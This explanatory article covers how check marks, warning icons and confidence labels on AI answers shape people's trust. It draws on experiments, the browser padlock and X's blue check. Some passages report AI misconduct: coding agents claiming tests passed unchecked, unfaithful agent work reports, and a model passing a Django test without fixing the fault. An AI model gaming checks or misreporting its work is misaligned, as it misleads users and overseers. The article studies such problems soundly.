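# How check marks and warning icons affect trust in AI answers

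## What status marks are and what calibrated trust requires

A status mark is a symbol or very short label that shows the standing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output. Examples include a check mark, a warning triangle, a coloured dot and the words "low confidence". Products put such marks on chatbot answers, single sentences within an answer and reports of finished tasks. Designers use them to help people decide when to act on an output and when to doubt it. Few researchers have tested bare icons. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on written confidence labels, percentages and explanations, and from older work on alarms and autopilots.

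Suppose a person asks a chatbot for the usual oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the chatbot answers that treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice a day. One version of the product adds a paragraph of reasoning about how doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response. A second version has a check mark beside the answer instead of the paragraph, and a third has a warning triangle. The answer is the same in all three, but the symbols give the person only a verdict on it, with no argument to follow.

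In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer, about labetalol, a houseplant or a physics problem, and asked them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the dose in the right answer. The two answers matched in tone and layout, and both ended with advice to consult a healthcare professional. Across the experiment, right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so participants could barely tell them apart by reading them. A status mark has to make that distinction easier.

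### Where a mark comes from

Check marks that look alike can have different origins. Some are based on a confidence score, a number that estimates how likely an output is to be correct. An interface might show a check mark for scores above 0.9 and a triangle for scores below 0.6. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) obtained such scores from the probabilities that a language model computes as it produces text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the score. Chatbots do not usually display these numbers. A mark based on them is only as good as their calibration, which is how closely the scores match the share of answers that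 prove correct.

Other marks show the result of a separate check that a product runs after generating an answer. In October 2024, Google's help page *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* described a button under the Gemini chatbot's responses that had Google Search look for related material. A green highlight on a statement meant that the search had found content that was likely similar, and orange meant that it had found content that was likely different, or nothing relevant. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an entry in a toolkit for designers, describes the colours as a visual way to express uncertainty. The colours were less definite than they looked, because a popular error could get a green highlight by matching similar text online, and orange covered both a contradiction and an empty search. By October 2026 the help page, now titled *View related sources from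 Gemini Apps*, described source links but no coloured check. Arena, a website where people compare AI models, has tried having several models examine each factual claim. The site highlights where the models agree or disagree, gives a percentage for how likely the claim is to be accurate, and lets users click to see the models' reasoning.

A language model can also write a mark into its own text, as it writes any other character. RTÉ's *How to detect text which has been written by ChatGPT* reports a Washington Post analysis of more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025, in which 70% of messages contained an emoji and about a third contained a check mark. Many of the check marks were probably decoration, such as bullets in a list. The habit may be fading. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a default model with fewer gratuitous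 emoji in May 2026. Model-written marks matter most on finished tasks. When a coding agent ends its report with a check mark beside "all tests pass", the reader can't tell from the mark whether the agent ran the tests.

### Trust, reliance and the two ways to fail

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on automatic systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an AI answer means acting on it. The review links the two through a chain from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when an operator trusts a machine but leaves it off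 because there is no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes the reverse case, in which a person has a low opinion of a system but has to use it anyway. If people report that a check mark makes them trust an answer more, that therefore doesn't show whether they would act on it.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, and Lee and See gave examples of both. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Automation researchers call these failures misuse and disuse. For AI outputs, the usual terms are over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance, which means rejecting a correct output that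 would have helped. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions and adds that under-reliance has been studied too little, although it can do as much harm. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues also count it as over-reliance when people hand over a decision they should have kept, and stress that people seldom over-rely on purpose.

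A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard contrary information, even when that information is correct. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Status marks can lead to both. A reader may accept the 500 mg dose because it has a check mark beside it, or overlook the mistake because there is no warning triangle.

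Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in each case. Lee and See used "calibration" for the overall match between trust and capability, which fails through either overtrust or distrust. They treated resolution and specificity as separate properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability, so someone who trusts a system about equally at its best and at its worst has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to the function in use and the present moment rather than to the system as a whole. The person who asked about labetalol needs all three, since a chatbot that is excellent on houseplants may be poor on drug doses, and may get one dose right and the next one wrong. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds a causal condition, that trust is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness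 causes it. A reader who believes the right answers only because they happen to be longer does not meet this condition.

### Why the right average is not enough

If a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right, a person who accepts them all accepts 20 errors, while a person who rejects them all avoids the errors but loses 80 right answers. Three other people each accept 80 answers, so their acceptance rate equals the system's accuracy, but each chooses a different 80.

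| What the person does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects all 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Accepts 80 at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts 80, including every error | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Accepts the 80 right ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

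If asked how far they trust the system, the last three people might all say "80%", and each would be right about the system. Yet they make 32, 40 and 0 mistakes. The person who accepts answers at random makes more mistakes than the one who accepts everything, who makes 20. Accepting everything is still not a good approach. Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow every suggestion of an accurate system may perform well but are merely complying, because they have not told good advice from bad.

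A person who knows only that 80 of 100 answers are right can decide only whether to accept all of them or none. Suppose each right answer the person accepts brings a benefit *b*, each wrong one does harm *c*, and a rejected answer does neither. Accepting everything then yields 80*b* − 20*c*, which is a gain only if *c* is less than four times *b*. That may be true for watering a plant, but it probably isn't for the dose of a heart drug, where a person who knows only the 80% figure should reject all 100 answers.

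A mark can help if answers with a check are right more often than answers with a warning. Suppose it puts a check on 70 answers, of which 66 are right, and a warning on the other 30, of which 14 are right. A person who accepts only the checked answers gets 66*b* − 4*c*, where *b* is the benefit of a right answer and *c* is the harm of a wrong one. This is a net gain as long as *c* is less than 16.5 times *b*. The person loses the 14 right answers under a warning unless they look those 30 up elsewhere, which is far less work than looking up all 100. If 80% of the answers under each symbol were right, the mark would add no information beyond the overall accuracy.

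People might learn from experience which of a system's answers to trust, without needing a mark. Ventura and colleagues tested something close to this with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged 15 computer assessments of skin lesions, which came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image regions that had influenced the result. The researchers told participants how accurate the system was overall and paid a bonus for good estimates of the quality of its predictions. Participants' judgements did not get closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases. They had little to learn from, because they saw few cases and never saw the correct diagnoses, but a person who asks a chatbot a medical question often has just as little. The study doesn't show whether the reliability score helped, because every participant saw one.

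### The case for marks and the case against

The case for marks starts with readers' limited time and attention. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more than people have, they may rely on the system's output without verifying it. Of the 1,000 American AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed, only 14 said they always verified answers, although on average respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time. Showing explanations is not a dependable remedy. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers, some with explanations. The explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Explanations also need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's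 confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, though they used models that are now old and questions those models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. A mark takes a moment to read and, if a sound measurement lies behind it, can carry information that the explanation lacks. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed would use a mark to decide "how much research I should put in myself".

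However, a mark doesn't show what it is based on. A reader who sees a check mark beside the labetalol dose cannot tell whether it reflects a high score, a web search or a habit of the model's prose, and has no reasoning to check for mistakes. Visible reasoning sometimes reveals an error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation, though only three of the explanations did so. Readers may also rely on a mark instead of using it to decide what to check. Another of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that "you double-checked, you verified", so she thought she would not need to. She also expected to skip the sources when in a rush. A label can also influence people whether or not the answer is correct. In the same researchers' experiment, which assigned high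 and low confidence without regard to correctness, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence indicator 3.62, a gap about as wide as that between right and wrong answers. The effect was small, and the indicators were words and percentages; only the interviewees saw a design with a check mark and a warning symbol.

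## Deciding what the mark says and checking how people read it

A check mark beside an AI answer has no fixed meaning. A designer could use it to show that the answer is correct, that the model is confident, that the sources support the answer, that software ran a check, or that an agent finished its task. The designer has to pick one meaning before choosing how to measure it, because each needs different evidence.

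Suppose a clinic worker asks an AI agent to look up the starting dose of labetalol and put it in a leaflet for patients. The agent finds a web page with a typo that gives the dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. It copies the figure into the leaflet and saves the file.

| Possible meaning of a check mark on the leaflet | True here? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is correct | No | The usual starting dose is 100 mg |
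| The model is confident | Yes | The model had just read the figure, so it gave 500 mg a high probability |
| The source supports the dose | Yes | The linked page gives 500 mg |
| Software ran a check | Yes | A program compared the leaflet with the page and found a match |
| The agent finished the task | Yes | The leaflet is complete and the agent saved it |

A designer could defend a check mark on this leaflet under any of the last four meanings, and a patient could still take five times the right dose. The dose can also be correct when none of those four meanings applies. For example, an agent might recall the correct dose from its training with low confidence, find no source, run no check and crash before saving the file.

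Some of these meanings also need to be more precise. An output can fail a software check, so a useful mark would have to show that the output passed. It would also have to show which parts of the answer it covers. A full answer about labetalol, for example, gives a starting dose, a maintenance dose and a daily maximum, and a single check mark underneath could apply to any or all of them.

Readers mostly want to know whether the answer is correct, but a product can seldom establish that when it shows the answer. If it could, it would correct wrong answers instead of marking them. Some answers are exceptions, such as a sum that a calculator can redo. For most others, the designer can honestly offer either an estimate, such as "about 95% of answers with this mark are right", or a report of something that happened, such as "this dose matches the linked page". A report is easier to justify, but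 readers may take it to mean more than it does.

### How people read "confidence"

Warren and colleagues found that people disagree about what an AI system's confidence is. In March 2025 they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. The participants looked at mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects, in which one answer had high confidence and the next had low confidence. One mock-up added a check mark or a warning symbol to the confidence label, with an arrow that opened more detail. Others used a plain label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or wording such as "reliable sources agree". The researchers report no reactions specific to the check mark or the warning symbol, so their findings are about confidence indicators in general.

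Some participants took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as the share that came from the cited source. One interviewee expected a confident system to have "double-checked". Several people changed their interpretation during the interview.

The differences would matter to someone who sees "85% confident" beside a dose of labetalol. A person who reads it as the chance that the answer is right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong, and would have good reason to look the dose up. A person who thinks 85% of the text is accurate can't tell whether the dose is in the other 15%. And if the figure measures how closely the answer matches its source, an answer that repeats the typing error on the web page can still score well.

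Participants also said they would find low confidence on a right answer confusing but acceptable. They considered high confidence on a wrong answer a serious failure, and one said, "I would probably not use AI again." Only a handful of young people took part, and they were reacting to imagined errors, so their answers don't predict how many users would stop using AI. But they do suggest that designers should take more care in defining what a check mark means than what a warning means.

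The same researchers' May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users shows the habits that a mark would have to fit into, though it did not test how people read one. Of those surveyed, 94.7% said they verified AI answers some of the time but not always, and another 39 people said they never did. The most common methods were looking for further information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and checking what other people online had written. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common, perhaps because few people think to do it. Asked what motivated them to double-check, 58.5% chose accuracy for their own information, 52.2% accuracy before sharing it with others and 38.9% high stakes.

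In the previous 30 days, 81% of respondents had received inaccurate information from a chatbot at least rarely. 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of answers, although people did poorly in the same researchers' experiment. Only 10.1% felt that chatbots gave them very much of the information they needed to judge whether an answer was trustworthy.

The survey also asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was *not* confident. The shares who considered it important were:

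| Topic | Share |
|---|---|
| Health or medical advice | 79% |
| Legal matters | 77% |
| Financial planning | 72% |
| Everyday information, such as recipes | 59% |
| Relationship and family advice | 58% |
| Role-playing, entertainment or games | 42% |

This is evidence that people want warnings. The question did not mention check marks, and people who want to be told about doubtful medical answers may not want check marks on the rest. Saying they want a warning is also weak evidence that they would understand one.

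### The browser padlock

For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of a site that used HTTPS, a protocol that protects the connection between browser and site. The padlock meant that nobody in between could read or alter the data, but a dishonest site could have a secure connection too. According to Google's account of the icon's history, quoted by Chrome Unboxed, HTTPS was once so rare that Internet Explorer showed an alert when a connection used it. The padlock made sense then because it distinguished the few sites that used HTTPS from the rest.

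In *It builds trust with the customers*, three Google researchers, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, surveyed 1,880 American users of Google's Chrome browser about the padlock icon. Each respondent saw a picture of an unfamiliar online shop whose address bar had a padlock, a neutral "tune" icon of the kind that apps use for settings, or no icon. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and chose its meanings from a list. Only 11% chose connection security alone. The other 89% misread the icon. Of all respondents, 59% chose connection security along with other meanings, and 30% chose only other meanings, such as protection from phishing, in which criminals imitate a real site to steal passwords. About half thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data on the site.

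Misreading the padlock was associated with more trust in the shop. Among respondents who mentioned the padlock when explaining how they had judged the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it agreed that the shop seemed trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. This is a correlation, and people who trust websites easily may also be quicker to assume that a padlock covers everything.

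Respondents were less willing to order from the same shop when the padlock was removed. With the padlock, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Among respondents who noticed that the padlock was missing, only about a fifth would have continued.

The researchers then showed everyone a panel with more details, including the words "connection is secure". Among people who had noticed the missing padlock, the share who would continue rose to 78%. The researchers conclude that browsers should put security information in such a panel, where there is room to explain it. But the panel described only the connection, and it reassured people about buying from a shop they did not know. They may have read too much into the sentence, just as others read too much into the icon. Designers can be more precise with more text, but readers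 may still misunderstand it.

In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would drop the padlock. The announcement, which 9to5Google quotes, cited 2021 research, probably the same survey, in which only 11% of participants knew precisely what the icon meant. By then HTTPS was the norm, and nearly all phishing sites had the padlock too. The FBI and other organisations had published guidance that the padlock does not show that a site is safe. Thurrott reports that Google chose a version of the tune icon to replace it and planned to roll it out on desktop and Android in early September.

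The padlock's history suggests two risks for AI marks. People may read too much into a mark, taking "this matches a source" to mean "this is true". A mark can also stop being useful while remaining accurate. In 2023 the padlock still described the connection correctly, but it no longer helped anyone tell a bank's site from a fake one. A check mark for "has a source" would likewise stop helping people tell right answers from wrong ones once nearly every answer came with a link.

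A browser can establish with near certainty that a connection is secure, whereas most AI marks rest on an estimate or an imperfect check. A reader can therefore be misled by misunderstanding an AI mark, or by understanding it correctly when the mark itself is wrong. Google could retire its padlock icon because secure connections had become the default and software could detect the exceptions. No AI product can yet detect all its wrong answers. However, an AI mark can sit beside a single sentence or number, so designers can limit its scope in a way they couldn't with the padlock.

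The figures themselves may not hold outside the survey, which used still pictures and an imaginary purchase. The researchers suspect that people think about the padlock less when they are really browsing.

### X's blue check mark

The padlock's meaning stayed the same as the web changed, but Twitter, now X, changed what its blue check mark meant while keeping the symbol. The European Commission (2026) sets out the history in a decision against X. Twitter introduced the badge in June 2009 to deal with people impersonating celebrities. Account holders applied for it and Twitter confirmed their identity, so the badge meant that an account belonged to the person or organisation it named.

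On 9 November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the badge became part of a subscription that cost $7.99 a month. Accounts impersonating public figures and companies, including the basketball player LeBron James and the drug maker Eli Lilly, appeared immediately, and Twitter paused the scheme after two days. It brought the subscription back in December with a few conditions, such as a verified phone number. The badge looked almost the same as before, and clicking on it still opened a box that said "This account is verified". For subscribers who went through an optional identity check, the box had nearly the same wording, "This account has been ID verified".

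X told the Commission that people reviewed the applications. In its preliminary findings, the Commission estimated from X's staffing that each review took no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average. Its preliminary view was that the design deceived users into believing that X had meaningfully vetted these accounts. The problem was that the badge implied a check X had not made. European law did not oblige X to verify anyone, as UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a notice from Poland's communications regulator, points out.

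By June 2025, X had tried to fix the problem by showing users a notice about what the badge meant (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Commission nevertheless fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. The badge accounts for only part of the sum, because the decision also covered X's advertising repository and researchers' access to its data (European Audiovisual Observatory, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). In Europe, X now calls badge holders "Premium" instead of "verified", and it explains on its help page that the badge indicates a subscription and does not mean that X has checked the holder's identity. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government backed that request in September 2026 (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

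Samyn and Rossetti (2026), in *Renting credibility*, a post for the European consumer organisation BEUC, argue that the public kept reading the badge the old way. BEUC campaigns on such issues, but the argument is plausible because users had had 13 years to learn the old meaning. The makers of an AI product could repeat the mistake without noticing. A team might first give check marks to answers that match two independent sources, then switch to the model's own confidence score because it is cheaper. The mark would look the same, so regular users would keep trusting it for a reason that no longer held. If the basis of a mark changes that much, the mark should change too.

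The case does not settle how the law would treat a misleading check mark in a chatbot, because it concerned badges on accounts, and the provision that the Commission applied covers the design of online platforms.

### Testing whether people understand the mark

A designer can find many of these misreadings before release with a comprehension test. The designer first writes down the mark's intended meaning in one sentence. For the labetalol answer, that might be "The dose in this answer is the same as the dose on the linked page." Without this sentence, the team will be tempted to count any favourable response as correct.

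The next step is to show the mark on a realistic screen to people like those who will use the product. People will make different guesses about a check mark alone on a white page than about one under a drug dose. Each participant should see only one version, because someone who has already seen the words "matches source" will know what to answer when shown the symbol alone.

The first question should ask broadly how the person would decide whether to use the answer, which shows whether they notice the mark at all. In the padlock survey, only 44% of the people who saw the icon mentioned it at that stage. The main question, "What do you think this symbol means here?", comes next, followed by "What would you do before using this answer?" Both should be open, because a list of options can suggest meanings that people would not have thought of. Respondents in the padlock survey chose the icon's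 meaning from a list and could tick several options, so some may have ticked whatever sounded reasonable, and an open question might have produced a figure quite different from 11%.

Two people should then sort the responses independently, without knowing which version each participant saw, and discuss the cases where they differ. For a check mark that means "matches the linked page", the sorting might look like this:

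| Response | Category |
|---|---|
| "The dose is what it says on that website" | Correct |
| "It looked something up" | Incomplete |
| "My question went through" | Wrong, probably harmless |
| "No idea" | Does not know |
| "A pharmacist has approved this" | Dangerous misreading |
| "It's definitely right, I can just take it" | Dangerous misreading |

A misreading is dangerous if it could lead someone to do harm or skip a check they need. Warning icons can cause dangerous misreadings too. Someone who sees a warning triangle beside a dose of labetalol might think the drug is dangerous, when the designer meant only that the answer is uncertain, and might stop taking medicine they need.

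Dangerous misreadings need to be counted separately because a single score can hide them. A team might test two designs on 200 people each. With design A, 160 people give the correct meaning, 24 give a dangerous one and 16 don't know. With design B, 144 give the correct meaning, 4 give a dangerous one and 52 don't know. More people understand A correctly (80% versus 72%), but six times as many misread it dangerously. B is probably the better choice for drug doses, since a person who doesn't understand a mark may ignore it or look the dose up. The team might reasonably prefer A for houseplants.

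Safety-sign designers also distinguish dangerous misreadings from other misreadings. ANSI Z535.3, the American standard for safety symbols, uses the term "critical confusion" for the dangerous ones, and the international standard ISO 9186 describes methods for testing how well people understand symbols. A product team should set its own limits before it sees the results, and set the limit for dangerous misreadings according to the harm they could cause.

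The limit also determines how many participants the team needs. If none of 50 participants gives a dangerous misreading, the true rate could still be about 6%, because at that rate about one in twenty samples of 50 would include no dangerous misreadings. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same assurance, the team would need about 300 participants with no dangerous misreadings. A test with eight people can reveal a misreading, as the interviews by Warren and colleagues did, but it can't show that a misreading is rare.

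If a design fails, the team can usually infer from the responses what to change. People who think a pharmacist approved the dose may need the words "matches linked page" beside the symbol or instead of it. The team should then test the new version on new participants, since even a precise phrase can mislead, as the browser panel may have done.

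## Finding a reliable measurement behind the mark

People who understand a mark can still misjudge an answer if the measurement behind the mark is poor. An AI product has six main kinds of measurement to choose from: the probabilities a model computes as it writes, the confidence it states when asked, agreement among repeated answers, support in retrieved sources, a second model's assessment, and a test that software has run. Before choosing, a designer needs a way to tell a reliable score from an unreliable one.

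### Calibration and discrimination

If a confidence score is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers that get 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones by giving the right ones higher values.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by score, often ten groups of equal width, as in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026). They then compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right:

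ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |*a*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ᵢ is the number in group *i*, *a*ᵢ is the share of answers in that group that are right, and *c*ᵢ is the group's average score. A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0. The calculated ECE depends partly on how many groups the researchers use.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

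Suppose again that a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. Two scores rate the same answers:

| | Scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.80 for all 100 answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 for 70 answers (66 right) and 0.70 for 30 answers (14 right) | 0.103 | 0.81 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for a mark, because every answer would get the same symbol. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns of this case. Score B is overconfident at both levels, but it separates the answers well enough to help someone decide which ones to look up. A designer can also correct B, but not A, by testing it on answers whose correctness is known and then replacing 0.99 with 0.94 and 0.70 with 0.47. This brings B's ECE to 0 without changing how it sorts the answers.

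Real scores can fail in the same way as A. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several scoring methods on trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. One method had an ECE of only 0.013, but its AUROC was 0.495. A company could truthfully call that score well calibrated, even though a check mark based on it would be about as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one.

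### Scores from the model itself

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software can turn these probabilities into a confidence score with almost no extra computation, as Steyvers and colleagues did. But the probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those words, which is different from whether the words are true, as with the mistyped dose of labetalol. When a right answer can be phrased in several ways, the model may also give each phrasing a low probability.

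*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies selling access to leading models often withhold the models' probabilities, so designers can't always get them. The paper also cites evidence that training on human feedback distorts these probabilities.

Any chatbot can state its confidence when asked, so this measurement is easier to obtain. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability from 0 to 100% with each answer. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for an exact word from a book, or for a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability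 and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer. Five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. A company that switches to a cheaper or newer model could therefore make a mark unreliable without changing the interface, so it should repeat the measurement after each switch.

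Newer models can predict their own success to some extent, even at the limit of their knowledge. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and state its chance for each. The researchers excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the rest. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that if you pick one problem it settled and one it didn't at random, it had given the settled one the higher chance about 71% of the time. This was a hard test because the model had already left out the problems it expected to fail on. It also stated its chances before starting work, whereas a mark on an answer could use what the model learned while working.

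*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a further weakness of stated confidence. The number changes with the wording of the request, and it doesn't separate whether the model is uncertain from whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately.

Software measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times. If four of five answers give the starting dose of labetalol as 100 mg, that dose scores 0.8. Longer answers are harder to compare because the software has to decide whether differently worded statements mean the same thing. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes this method as moderately good at detecting invented claims and says it costs two or three times as much as a single answer. The method can catch errors that vary between attempts but misses those that the model repeats, such as when all five attempts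 take a dose of 500 mg from the same faulty web page.

### Evidence from outside the answer

A product can instead compare an answer with its sources. It is easier to check that a cited page exists than to check that it supports the claim. Basu built a system that fetches cited web addresses again, and it caught 78.4% of the invented ones while adding 200 to 500 milliseconds. When the system had a record of an agent's web requests, it confirmed only that the agent had fetched the source, and a fetched page may not support the claim. At best, comparing an answer with its sources can justify the label "matches the linked page".

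A second model can judge an answer, or the record of an agent's work, with results that range from poor to good. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed simulated tasks, such as changing a flight. The best combination of model and instructions reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a simple program that counted words and word pairs reached about 0.83. The judges tended to believe agents that ended with confident language, and giving them the full task specification did not solve the problem.

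The judges in that study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, in which GPT-6 Astra was given reports by coding agents and the record of what each agent had done. When it was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, meaning false or unsupported ones, it found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When it used a procedure built on a list of common reporting errors, those figures rose to 87% and 91%.

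If a product put a check mark beside every claim the judge did not flag, about 10% of the check marks would be on unfaithful claims with the simple request, and about 3% with the more detailed procedure. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers warn that their own labels may share errors with the detector.

A judge also needs something to compare the answer with. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied judges that had only a description, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and not the correct temperature. The judges' agreement with human raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters had the same descriptions and also did poorly. In 18 cases they disagreed with a program that recomputed the correct values, and a review found the program right in 16 of those cases and the raters right in none.

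The remaining option is to run a test, such as redoing a calculation or executing a program. This can give a definite result, but only about what the test covers. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes two coding models that tried to fix the same fault in Django, software for building websites. The "flush" command, which should send waiting text immediately, did nothing. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and checked for any sign of a flush. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, made every write trigger a flush. This passed the test, but the flush command still did nothing, and the change caused errors in some outputs that had worked before. The other model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command itself. A "test passed" check mark would have been accurate for both repairs, even though only Devstral's fixed the fault.

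### What happens when labels are wrong

All of these measurements have some error, so designers need to know how a wrong label affects the people who see it. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 126 people were asked to name the city in each of a series of photos. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and chose again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

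Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident and 6.5 points when it was underconfident. People followed more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident. Only about a quarter of the people in each of these two groups noticed that the confidence percentages were inaccurate.

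In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high or too low and gave them feedback on their answers. About three-quarters of those with a badly calibrated AI now recognised the problem. They also trusted the AI's suggestions less and rejected good advice, so their results did not improve. This suggests that a company can't make up for a bad score by warning people about it.

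In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence labels instead of percentages. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI described as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, which was better than the roughly 26% that participants in a pilot study got right on their own.

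On eight puzzles the label matched the accuracy of the advice, with high confidence on right answers and low confidence on wrong ones. On seven it was reversed, and on the other five it read "moderately confident". Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from first to final answer where the label matched, and by 2 points where it did not.

The researchers also calculated two measures of bias. For people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, the automation bias measure compares how often they followed the advice with how often they kept their answer. For people who were wrong at first and then saw right advice, the conservatism bias measure compares how often they kept their answer with how often they switched. For both measures, a value of 1 means the mistake was as common as the good decision.

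| | Label matched | Label did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Mismatched labels made both mistakes more common, but the effect on conservatism bias was much larger. When correct advice came with a low-confidence label, most people whose first answer was wrong kept that answer. Designers who add warnings freely to be on the safe side therefore risk leading people to reject good advice.

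The study shows that people follow labels, but every piece of advice came with one, so it does not show that labels are better than no labels. Some or all of the 20-point gain might have come from the advice alone. The matched labels, which the researchers call "calibrated" in an unusual sense of the word, were also never wrong. No measurement in real use sorts answers perfectly, so a real mark would probably help less. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the result. That may be why automation bias was lower with the moderate label (0.07) than with the low one (0.14).

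### Marks the model writes itself

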